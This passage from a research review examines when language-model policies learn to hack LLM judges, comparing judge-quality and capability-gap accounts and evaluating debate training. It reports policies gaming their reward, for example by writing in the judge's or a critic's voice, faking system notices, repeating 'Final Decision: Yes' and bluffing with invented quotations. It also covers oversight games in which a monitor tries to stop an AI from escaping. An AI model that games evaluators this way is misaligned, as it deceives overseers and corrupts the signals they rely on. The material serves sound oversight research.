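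The judge account doesn't fully predict the table either. Every judge had a lower AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers than on the 0.5B policy's, so the judges' errors should have been easier for the stronger policy to exploit. Perhaps the 1.5B policy changed less at each step, as Gao and colleagues' larger policy did. Wang also checked whether its wrong answers came from harder problems by looking only at the 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training. The 1.5B policy's late fooled fraction was still lower on these problems (0.66 against 0.83 with the 3B Qwen judge, and 0.34 against 0.37 with the 7B one), so harder problems don't seem to be the explanation.

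### What correlates with hacking across all 12 pairs

Wang also calculated rank correlations over the 12 pairs, with 95% intervals. Both accounts predict a negative correlation with the plateau and a positive one with onset.

| | Correlation with judge's AUC | Correlation with gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Onset (0.3 threshold) | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

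Better judges had lower plateaus, and this is the only one of the four correlations whose interval excludes zero. This doesn't show that AUC is a better predictor than the gap, because the difference between the two plateau correlations is 0.38, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.95. For onset, the difference is 0.36, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.91. Wang concludes that he cannot formally separate the two accounts with his data. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because they treat the 12 pairs as independent when many share a judge or a policy.

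Adding judges would do little to fix this. Wang's gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus a constant for each policy, so AUC and the gap rank the judges identically for any one policy. Only differences between policies can distinguish AUC from the gap, and Wang had only two policies. The planned comparisons and the table of policy changes are therefore more informative than the correlations, even though they involve fewer pairs.

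The link between AUC and hacking may also hold only for judges that haven't been fine-tuned for judging. Lyu and colleagues did three training runs on hard problems against each of two related judges. The policy exploited the original judge in only one run, but exploited the more accurate, fine-tuned judge in all three.

### Larger judges within a family, and differences between families

For the 0.5B policy, the plateau fell as the judge grew within each family.

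| Judge family | Smallest judge | Middle | Largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.98 (1.5B) | 0.82 (3B) | 0.37 (7B) |
| Llama | 0.83 (3B) | – | 0.67 (8B) |
| OLMo-2 | 0.99 (1B) | – | 0.85 (7B) |

The evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5. The interval for the OLMo-2 difference touches zero, and the Llama and OLMo-2 judges differ in release as well as size. The trend agrees with the result from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose stronger judge reduced exploitation but did not end it. Because only the judge varies here, the trend fits both the judge-quality and capability-gap accounts.

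The differences between families are a bigger problem for measuring the gap in parameters. The three largest judges were between 15 and 16 times the size of the policy, yet their plateaus ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. AUC ranks these three correctly but leaves a lot unexplained. The 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge had almost the same AUC on the 0.5B policy's answers (0.844 and 0.842), but their plateaus were 0.82 and 0.67.

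Wang looked for a better predictor than AUC by screening eight other statistics that a developer could measure before training. On the first eight pairs, the best of these had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the plateau (ignoring sign), compared with 0.76 for AUC. It mostly reflected how extreme a judge's scores were. Wang fixed its predictions and then trained the 0.5B policy against three new judges. The statistic put two of them in the wrong order, while AUC ranked all three correctly. This is weak support for AUC, since a random ranking of three judges is right one time in six, but it suggests that the other statistic had done well partly because Wang selected it on the original judges.

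### Whether exploits found against one judge fooled another

If a policy exploits errors specific to its own judge, a second judge should reject its wrong answers. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and had the 3B Llama judge score them, without further training. Those that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly worked on Llama. The fooled fraction was 0.05 for the 0.5B policy's answers and −0.18 for the 1.5B policy's. A negative value means Llama accepted these answers less often than the wrong answers the policy wrote before training. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges worked somewhat better on Llama, with fooled fractions from 0.07 to 0.36. However, the values for the 7B judge include some correct answers that the scoring program had marked wrong.

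An answer may have to be more plausible to fool a better judge, and may therefore fool other judges too, but the types of error give no evidence of this. If weaker judges accepted cruder mistakes, arithmetic slips should be more common among the answers that fooled them, but they weren't. The counts were 10, 12 and 9 out of 40 for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen judges.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports much stronger transfer on the same set of maths problems. Zhou trained a 4B Qwen3 model on its own verdicts, so it was both policy and judge. An 8B Llama judge accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before this training and 57% after. The acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92% for a 12B Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% for a 14B Qwen3 judge.

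Wang's formula converts these figures to fooled fractions of about 0.17 for Llama, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.46 for the larger Qwen3. The comparison is rough because Zhou re-scored all the policy's wrong answers, while Wang re-scored only those that had fooled the original judge. Still, Zhou's result for Llama is within the range Wang found for answers from the stronger Qwen judges. The two studies may disagree mainly because Wang tested transfer only to a Llama judge.

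### Changing how a judge works without changing the model

In one of Zhou's experiments, the policy had to answer without reasoning, which held its accuracy to about 20%. The same model, acting as the judge, solved 93% of the problems when it worked on them without seeing the policy's answer. The judge was therefore much better than the policy at solving the problems, yet after training it accepted 91% of the policy's wrong answers when it simply graded them.

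Telling the judge to recompute the answer before grading only lowered the share of wrong answers it accepted to 72%. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems. Zhou also repeated the training with a reward that depended on whether the policy's answer matched one the judge had reached without seeing it. In three repetitions, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

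The same model was the judge in every test, so its lead over the policy in solving skill didn't change. Only its error rate changed, and the hacking stopped. This favours the judge account, unless the gap is measured by skill at judging, since the change of procedure widened that gap too. But the gap account is then hard to distinguish from the judge account.

This method still depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem, because committing to an answer first helps little if that answer is wrong. In a programming test where Zhou selected the best of 16 answers instead of training, the method reduced an 8B judge's overestimate but slightly increased that of a 1.7B judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

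### The missing case of a clearly weaker judge

Wang's evidence against the gap account is limited mainly because nearly all his judges were more capable than their policies, whereas Kenton and colleagues' claim concerns judges that are weaker than the policy. The size of the gap might matter a great deal when the judge is weaker, even if it might make no difference once the judge is stronger.

Wang added the 0.6B Qwen3 judge to address this, but it solved nearly as many problems as the 1.5B policy, so it was smaller but not much less skilled. He compared it with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge grading the same policy. The smaller judge had a slightly higher AUC (0.702 against 0.677). Its onset was about the same at the 0.3 threshold (18 steps against 17) and if anything later at 0.5 (30 against 21). The plateaus were 0.98 and 0.97, which left almost no room for the smaller judge to do worse.

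The experiment showed no sign that being smaller than the policy made the judge easier to fool. But the two judges also differed in Qwen generation and prompt format, and Wang had written in advance that comparing them could not show which account was correct.

The experiment also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. All the problems were grade-school maths, no policy had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges gave one-word verdicts. With only two policies, Wang could easily have missed a skill level beyond which a policy starts to find a different kind of error.

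### How reliable the results are

Each pair had only two to four runs, and runs of the same pair sometimes differed a lot. Of the four runs of the 1.5B policy against the 7B judge, three reached the 0.5 threshold, at steps 51, 88 and 90, and the fourth had not reached it by step 150.

Wang wrote a plan for each stage and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the runs. The plan for the two main comparisons included the 0.5 threshold but called the comparisons descriptive, not formal tests. He added the gap formula, the 12-pair correlations and the results at the 0.3 threshold for these comparisons after seeing the data. The formula did not create the result, though, because both comparisons keep the same direction when the gap is measured by the ratio of parameters instead.

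The scoring program sometimes misread a correct answer as wrong. Of 300 checked answers that the program had marked wrong but judges had accepted, 17 were correct, and 12 of these came from the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge. A more generous scoring rule lowers that pair's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37, which slightly widens the contrast with the 3B judge.

Wang, the only author, used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to write the code, run the training, calculate the statistics and draft the paper. He directed the work, checked the figures and read the samples of answers. An AI agent traced every number in the paper to a saved result, which should catch copying errors but not mistakes in the code that produced the results. Wang promises to release the code and logs.

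Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply. Lyu and colleagues' runs against seven judges all started from the same 1.5B model, so they cannot separate the two explanations either.

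## Weak judges training stronger policies

Kenton and colleagues tested a policy against a clearly less capable judge, which Wang's study did not do. The gap account should work best in this case. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems, and the policy soon overtook it. The policy then learned to hack the judge, as the gap account predicts, although other explanations also fit the result.

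### Learning from fixed labels

A weak model can teach a stronger one under some conditions. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models to predict labels produced by weaker ones and found that this could bring out abilities the strong models already had. The strong model can become more accurate than its teacher if it doesn't reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. Too much training can undo this benefit by making the strong model overfit the weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error and recommends against excessive training for this reason.

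A live judge scores whatever the policy writes, so training can change how often the judge is wrong. The share of wrong labels in a fixed dataset stays at 1% throughout training, but if a live judge wrongly accepts a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the policy's output, training makes that kind of answer more common. The success of weak-to-strong generalization with fixed labels therefore doesn't show that a weak judge can safely supply rewards.

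### What the policy did to its weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues used competition-style maths problems, half for training and half for validation. The policy reasoned privately and then wrote a solution. The judge saw the question and the solution, but not the private reasoning or the correct answer. It gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the fraction of verdicts that accepted it.

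They measured the judge's performance by the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.63. If the policy then learns to write wrong answers so persuasively that the judge accepts 25 of the 30, the MCC falls to 0.15, even though the judge still accepts the same 65 right answers.

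When the policy trained alone against the judge, its reward on validation problems kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge's MCC fell steadily. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers included passages that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 60%, nearly all did. The policy also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

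In one of the published examples, a boss adds nine letters in order to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the problem asks how many orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch and counted the subsets of the other seven letters, which gave 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may already be typed, or may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all the subsets gives 704. The policy then wrote comments in the voices of a critic who found no flaws and a judge who praised the logic. The real judge repeated the policy's steps and accepted 128.

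### Whether overtaking the judge caused the hacking

The judge got steadily worse after the policy had overtaken it, which is consistent with the gap account. A plausible mechanism is that a judge that can't solve a problem has to rely more on the solution it is grading.

But as the policy's skill increased with training, so did the number of answers it had tried and the number of rewards it had collected for misjudged ones. The policy also overtook the judge so early that there is hardly any earlier period to compare with. A useful comparison would train the same policy for just as long against a judge that stayed ahead of it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain in detail why or when hacking arises relative to mathematical improvement.

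After the peak, the policy's accuracy fell, so its measured lead over the judge shrank, yet the hacking got worse. This is hard to explain with the gap account unless the policy still had the ability and had merely stopped using it. In that case, the lead that matters is in a hidden ability that nobody measured.

The policy did not need to be better at maths than the judge to exploit it. Writing "the judge is convinced" takes no mathematical skill, and Liu and colleagues' small policy fooled much stronger judges with a similar trick. The prompt may also have made impersonation easier to discover. It mentioned a judge who would evaluate the policy's answer and an opponent named Bob who would scrutinize it, which probably made the policy more likely to write in their voices.

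A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues could explain why accuracy peaks early while the proxy reward keeps rising, whichever model is more capable. They repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. When the rewards came from an answer key, the policy improved faster on the training problems but did worse on new ones. When the rewards came from the judge, the gap between training and new problems was much smaller. They infer that convincing a judge generalizes more easily than solving problems, perhaps because a judge makes similar errors across questions while mathematical skills are more specific.

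In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless something prevents it. This conflicts with a strong version of the gap account, since it implies that a more capable judge might delay hacking but would not stop it. They did not test this hypothesis with a judge stronger than the policy.

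### Making the judge weaker still

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this version faster, which fits both accounts because only the judge changed. These restrictions also left the judge little room to check a solution, so it may have been weaker than expected from its parameter count.

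Another of their experiments kept the same weakened judge but made the policy's starting accuracy much lower by instructing the policy to give convincing but wrong answers. Accuracy rose as training overrode the instruction, then declined as the policy hacked the judge. This hacking was slower than under the ordinary prompt.

A less accurate policy therefore hacked the same judge more slowly, as the gap account predicts. But both runs used the same underlying model, so the instruction changed its behaviour more than its ability. Kenton and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the gap. They think the policy spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction. By then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain from hacking.

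### Oversight as a contest between two ratings

Engels and colleagues give a more precise account of when a capability gap should matter. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- In the debate game, a judge has to choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite sides.
- In the backdoor game, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the code.
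- In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

Engels and colleagues compared each model's Elo ratings in the two roles with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. They modelled skill in a role, E, as a function of general ability, g:

- E = E₁ when g is below a threshold g₁;
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂;
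- E = E₂ when g is above g₂.

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference. Above g₂, it plays as well as the game allows. Between them, the slope α is the amount of skill in the role that each extra point of general ability adds.

The overseer's chance of winning depends on the role ratings, so the effect of a gap in general ability depends on the slopes. Suppose a model with a general rating of 1000 would be equally good in either role, and it oversees an opponent with a general rating of 1400. If the opponent's slope is 1, it has a 400-point advantage in the game and the overseer wins 9% of the time. If the slope is 0.25, the advantage is 100 points and the overseer wins 36% of the time. If the slope is zero, the overseer wins half the time.

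The measured slopes differed a lot between games. In the debate game and the wargame, overseers improved with general ability while their opponents hardly did. In the backdoor game, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did. Stronger models won that game more often because more of their backdoors worked, though the working backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues estimate that when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the wargame. These estimates assume the overseer can use a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, if that improves its chances. The debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

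The model describes single contests. Engels and colleagues prompted the opponents to defeat their overseers but did not train them to, whereas a policy in training can learn from each success. An overseer with an 800-point advantage in its role would lose only about 1% of contests. But a policy that made 9,600 attempts, as many as in each of Wang's runs, would still succeed about 95 times, and training could reinforce whatever had worked. A large advantage in single contests therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy won't learn to exploit its evaluator.

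### How debate training works

In *debate training*, a second player looks for flaws in the policy's answers before the judge decides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters for a reading task. Judges were about 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same models before training. Training a consultant, which argues for an answer without an opponent, produced no such gain. Kenton and colleagues later asked whether debate also prevents reward hacking and makes the policy more accurate.

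They used one model as both solver and critic. Each round had five steps:

1. The solver reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique within a word limit.
3. The frozen judge reads all the visible text and gives eight verdicts on whether the solver's final answer is right.
4. If a share r of the verdicts favours the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.
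5. The optimizer updates the shared model, using its answers in both roles.

The judge still doesn't see the correct answer, but a trick that would fool the judge now also has to survive criticism from a model as capable as the one that produced it. After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

A longer version adds a rebuttal, in which the solver replies to the critique before the judge decides. The solver receives the same reward for the rebuttal as for the original solution.

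### What debate training achieved

With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The average peak accuracies on validation problems were:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, which seems right. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a policy that stays near its peak is safer than one the developer must stop training at the right moment.

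Debate also put the policy further ahead of its judge in solving accuracy than training without debate did, yet the policy hacked the judge less. A lead in solving accuracy is therefore not enough to cause rapid hacking. The gap account fits this result only if the judge and critic are treated as a single, more capable evaluator.

The comparison rests on few runs. There were three single-player runs, four debate runs that differed in prompts or word limits, and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

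The debate runs also used a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver's answers. Slower training alone could delay hacking, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy under debate reached a higher peak about 40% of the way through the run and stayed there. A single-player run at the lower learning rate would show how much of the stability came from the critic.

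The runs with the weakened judge give further evidence that the debate itself helped. The judge's MCC was least stable with no critic, more stable with a critic, and most stable with a critic and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate as it was under the standard judge with only a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at a similar rate, which led Kenton and colleagues to suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. If so, a judge's error rate before training doesn't fully predict how reliable it will stay during training, contrary to a simple version of the judge account.

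Two other changes worsened the results. When the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of grading one, the policy hacked it faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Dividing solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### The critic also exploited the judge

Debate training worked only with limits on the length of the critic's responses. Without them, the critic wrote much longer responses and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

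Even with a limit, the critic did not argue honestly. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and putting its accusations in capital letters.

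The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its argument to a solution it has already read, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage but may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, debate training raised accuracy while judge hacking got worse. The experiment used easier maths problems, most of which the policy could already solve. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. This happened with a small Llama judge and, more slowly, with a stronger judge that was the same model as the critic, so the critic didn't need a stronger underlying model than the judge's. The solver could still improve because a correct solution presumably remained more likely to be accepted than a wrong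 one.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to help the judge. They froze the solver and used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly at this, but it learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions itself. It could therefore learn to recognize correct solutions more easily than it could learn to convince the judge.

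### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied which judges benefit from a critic, without training any models. A stronger model wrote an answer, a second copy of that model acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. They compared this setup with *consultancy*, in which the stronger model argues for its own answer with no critic.

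The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone and how much better the judge did with debate than with consultancy. The last column gives this difference in *macro-F1*, a classification measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. The logic problems are visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Change with debate (points) |
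|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, and the small changes in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. The difference in solving skill does not predict which pairs benefited, since the first two pairs had almost the same difference but only one benefited.

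Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge was when it saw only the answer. Those judges also checked less once a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% under consultancy but only 16–31% under debate. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

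Where debate helped, it mostly reduced false positives, the errors that reward hacking depends on, by between 7 and 10 percentage points.

Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds maths problems, and the results on them give some reason for caution. gpt-oss-20B had a macro-F1 of 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate only undid the harm from one-sided argument. The gains on code and logic are more convincing, because the judges in the three pairs that improved did better with debate than with the answer alone.

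The post also reports that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. For Qwen3.5-35B on code, recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder problems explain some of this, because critics are more often wrong on them. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges were mostly accepting the critics' verdicts without checking them. A judge that does this is only as hard to fool as its critic. That could matter a lot once training rewards the critic for winning, though it matters little while the critic is trying to be accurate.

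### Whether the critic has to train too

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n sampling to test how optimizing solutions and critiques affects accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to 50 solutions to each problem and up to 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model judged them. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, but adding an ordinary critique to each solution reversed the decline. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, optimizing against the same judge without any critic raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weaker judge did not always lead to overoptimization.

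In Arcadia's experiments, choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. The two results may be compatible, since reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, can move the solver towards arguments that a frozen critic handles badly. Arcadia could also have missed a small benefit, because its main experiments covered only 28 problems and its estimates became noisier as it optimized the critic harder.

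## What the policy must be able to do to find an error

The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained needed no mathematical skill to write in its judge's voice, but it had to do so at least once before training could reward it. How often a policy produces answers that its judge misjudges depends partly on the policy, so its abilities can matter even if they don't have to exceed the judge's. Lyu and colleagues tested this by changing how often a policy produced certain bad answers without changing its judges.

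### Planting exploits in a policy

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of worthless answers to maths problems. Thirteen came from *From Accuracy to Robustness* by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), including lone symbols, random characters, "Final Decision: Yes" repeated five times, fake system notices, and unsupported claims that the answer was correct. The fourteenth consisted of opening phrases, such as "Thought process:", that Zhao and colleagues had tested. A detection program assigned an answer to a family only if that family's pattern dominated the answer, so answers with a boxed result or real mathematical work never counted.

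The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers by itself, and only 19 of 174,760 samples belonged to any of the families. In the run without planted patterns described earlier, it wrote only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited its fine-tuned judge. Lyu and colleagues also built an artificial judge that accepted every answer without a boxed result. The policy began exploiting that judge at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers.

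Those two runs differ in both the judge and the kind of answer that counts as an exploit, so they don't isolate the policy's contribution. To isolate it, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each family of worthless answers made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these doses so that every family had each dose once. The dose changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

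They then predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first from its *exposure*, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start:

exposure = 256 × p × a,

where 256 is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the policy's answers that show the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems, which works out to about 3.3 rewards per step. The judge accepted a vague claim that theorems proved the answer on 90% of problems, but only 0.59% of the policy's answers made that claim. This works out to about 1.4 rewards per step, and the policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim first.

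### How well exposure predicted the first exploit

There were 36 main runs. Four judges each graded all three versions of the policy, separately on hard and easy problems, for 24 runs. Three other judges graded all three versions on the hard problems only, for nine more. The last three runs were controls with nothing planted. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the only reward came from the judge, which was given a reference answer.

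Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice each. For each family, Lyu and colleagues counted how many of the 200 answers belonged to it, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge. An *exploitation event* occurred when a family's share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations. The family with the earliest event was the winner.

Twelve of the 33 runs with planted patterns had an event, and the winning pattern had the highest exposure in all 12. Lyu and colleagues later ran six more, with only two planted patterns in each. They chose each pair so that either the judge accepted the higher-exposure pattern less often or the policy produced it less often.

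| Score used for the prediction | Winners named, 12 main runs | Winners named, 6 two-pattern runs | AUC, 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0.937 |
| Policy's production rate alone | 2 | 4 | 0.847 |

The AUC is the probability that a pattern the policy exploited scores higher than one it didn't. By this measure, the judge's acceptance rate alone does nearly as well as exposure, mainly because most patterns that a judge rarely accepts never succeed. The policy's production rate helps more in predicting which of several viable patterns will come first. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later exploited another pattern that the judge accepted more often.

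The control runs give the most direct evidence that exploitation depends partly on the policy. Against the same judge and the same hard problems, all three versions with planted patterns exploited the judge, and none of the three controls did. Higher doses also led to more events: none among 112 combinations of run and family at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest. The trend narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), partly because all nine events involved just four families.

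One of the judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had 35 billion parameters, about 23 times as many as the policy. It rejected nearly every pattern but accepted "{" on 85% of problems. The policy exploited this judge when "{" had the highest dose in fine-tuning, but not when "{" had the lowest. Teaching the policy to write "{" more often does little to narrow the judge's advantage in mathematics.

### Why exploits spread only on hard problems

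Every event in the main runs occurred on the hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on the easy problems, which the original policy solved 76% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by how the optimizer weights answers. After comparing each reward with the average for the same problem, it divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards for all eight answers. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of

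√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

At the start of training, the most easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives a weight of 1.9, and about 65% of answers to easy problems, which gives a weight of 0.7. When a judge accepts a worthless answer to a hard problem, that answer is often the only one of the eight to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. Training reinforces a worthless answer to an easy problem less, because several correct answers also earn a reward.

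So weakness at the task can make a policy more likely to exploit its judge, the opposite of what we would expect from the gap account. The evidence is imperfect because the hard and easy problems came from different sources in different proportions, but the arithmetic applies wherever an optimizer scales rewards this way.

### What planting leaves out

Planting an exploit shows what happens once a policy can produce it, but not how a policy acquires that ability. Developers may plant exploits by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that reward hacking resurfaced during reinforcement learning when 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained it.

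A policy can also find exploits without any planting. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with the same kind of fine-tuned judge that the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had failed to exploit unaided, and the larger policy did exploit it. Greater ability may not be the reason, because the larger policy was a base model with no training in following instructions, and such a model may well produce more stray symbols and unfinished answers. The judge also graded only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Lyu and colleagues used one policy size throughout, so their experiment can't show how size affects how often a policy produces exploits without planting.

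### One run out of sixteen

It can be hard to predict whether and when a policy will find an error in its judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), an informal report, describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four mixtures of training data. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with rewards from GPT-4o, which had the reference answers. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted around 5% of the policy's answers to SimpleQA, a separate set of questions. Within a few hundred more steps, it accepted about 95%. None of the other runs showed anything similar.

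The policy had started to write longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections, but it had not learned more facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su treats this sample as the cleaner measurement but doesn't explain why its acceptance rate is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

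Su then asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content, and graded them again. Acceptance of answers from models that hadn't hacked rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, so the judge did seem to favour this style. Su argues that the hacking policy's answers had little left to gain. That holds for HotpotQA, where acceptance of its answers fell by 4 points, but on SimpleQA it rose by 10, almost as much as for the other models. Results from a second reformatting model fit Su's explanation better. Su did not report checking whether the reformatting had left the facts unchanged.

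Any of the four models could presumably write headings and bullet points, and GPT-4o was much more capable than Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, trained on the same questions with the same judge and did not hack it. So neither the ability to produce the style nor a smaller capability gap between policy and judge was enough for hacking to emerge. The long flat period before the jump resembles the late rise in Liu and colleagues' runs. It would be consistent with the policy at first combining the elements of the style too rarely for training to reinforce the combination.

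This is a single run with no repeats, so the result could equally reflect something particular to that model and dataset. The proportion of one in 16 also makes the event look rarer than it was, because four of the runs trained only on mathematics, with no rewards from GPT-4o, and only four used HotpotQA alone. Su later switched to a shorter grading prompt and saw no more hacking in many further runs, but without repeats of the original run, it is hard to know how much the new prompt helped.

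### Sudden changes as policies grow

Exploits like headings and braces need very little skill. Others need more, and a policy may have to reach some threshold of ability before it can use them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before most of the work on language models, using simulations where a fixed formula supplied the reward.

The study used four environments: motorway traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. It tested nine proxy rewards across them, each of which left out or misweighted part of the true goal. It varied a policy's ability in four ways: network size, training length, action precision, and observation accuracy. Network size was the main one, and the number of parameters varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

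As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, it fell suddenly at a particular size, a drop that Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. Three were in the traffic simulation and one was in the epidemic simulation.

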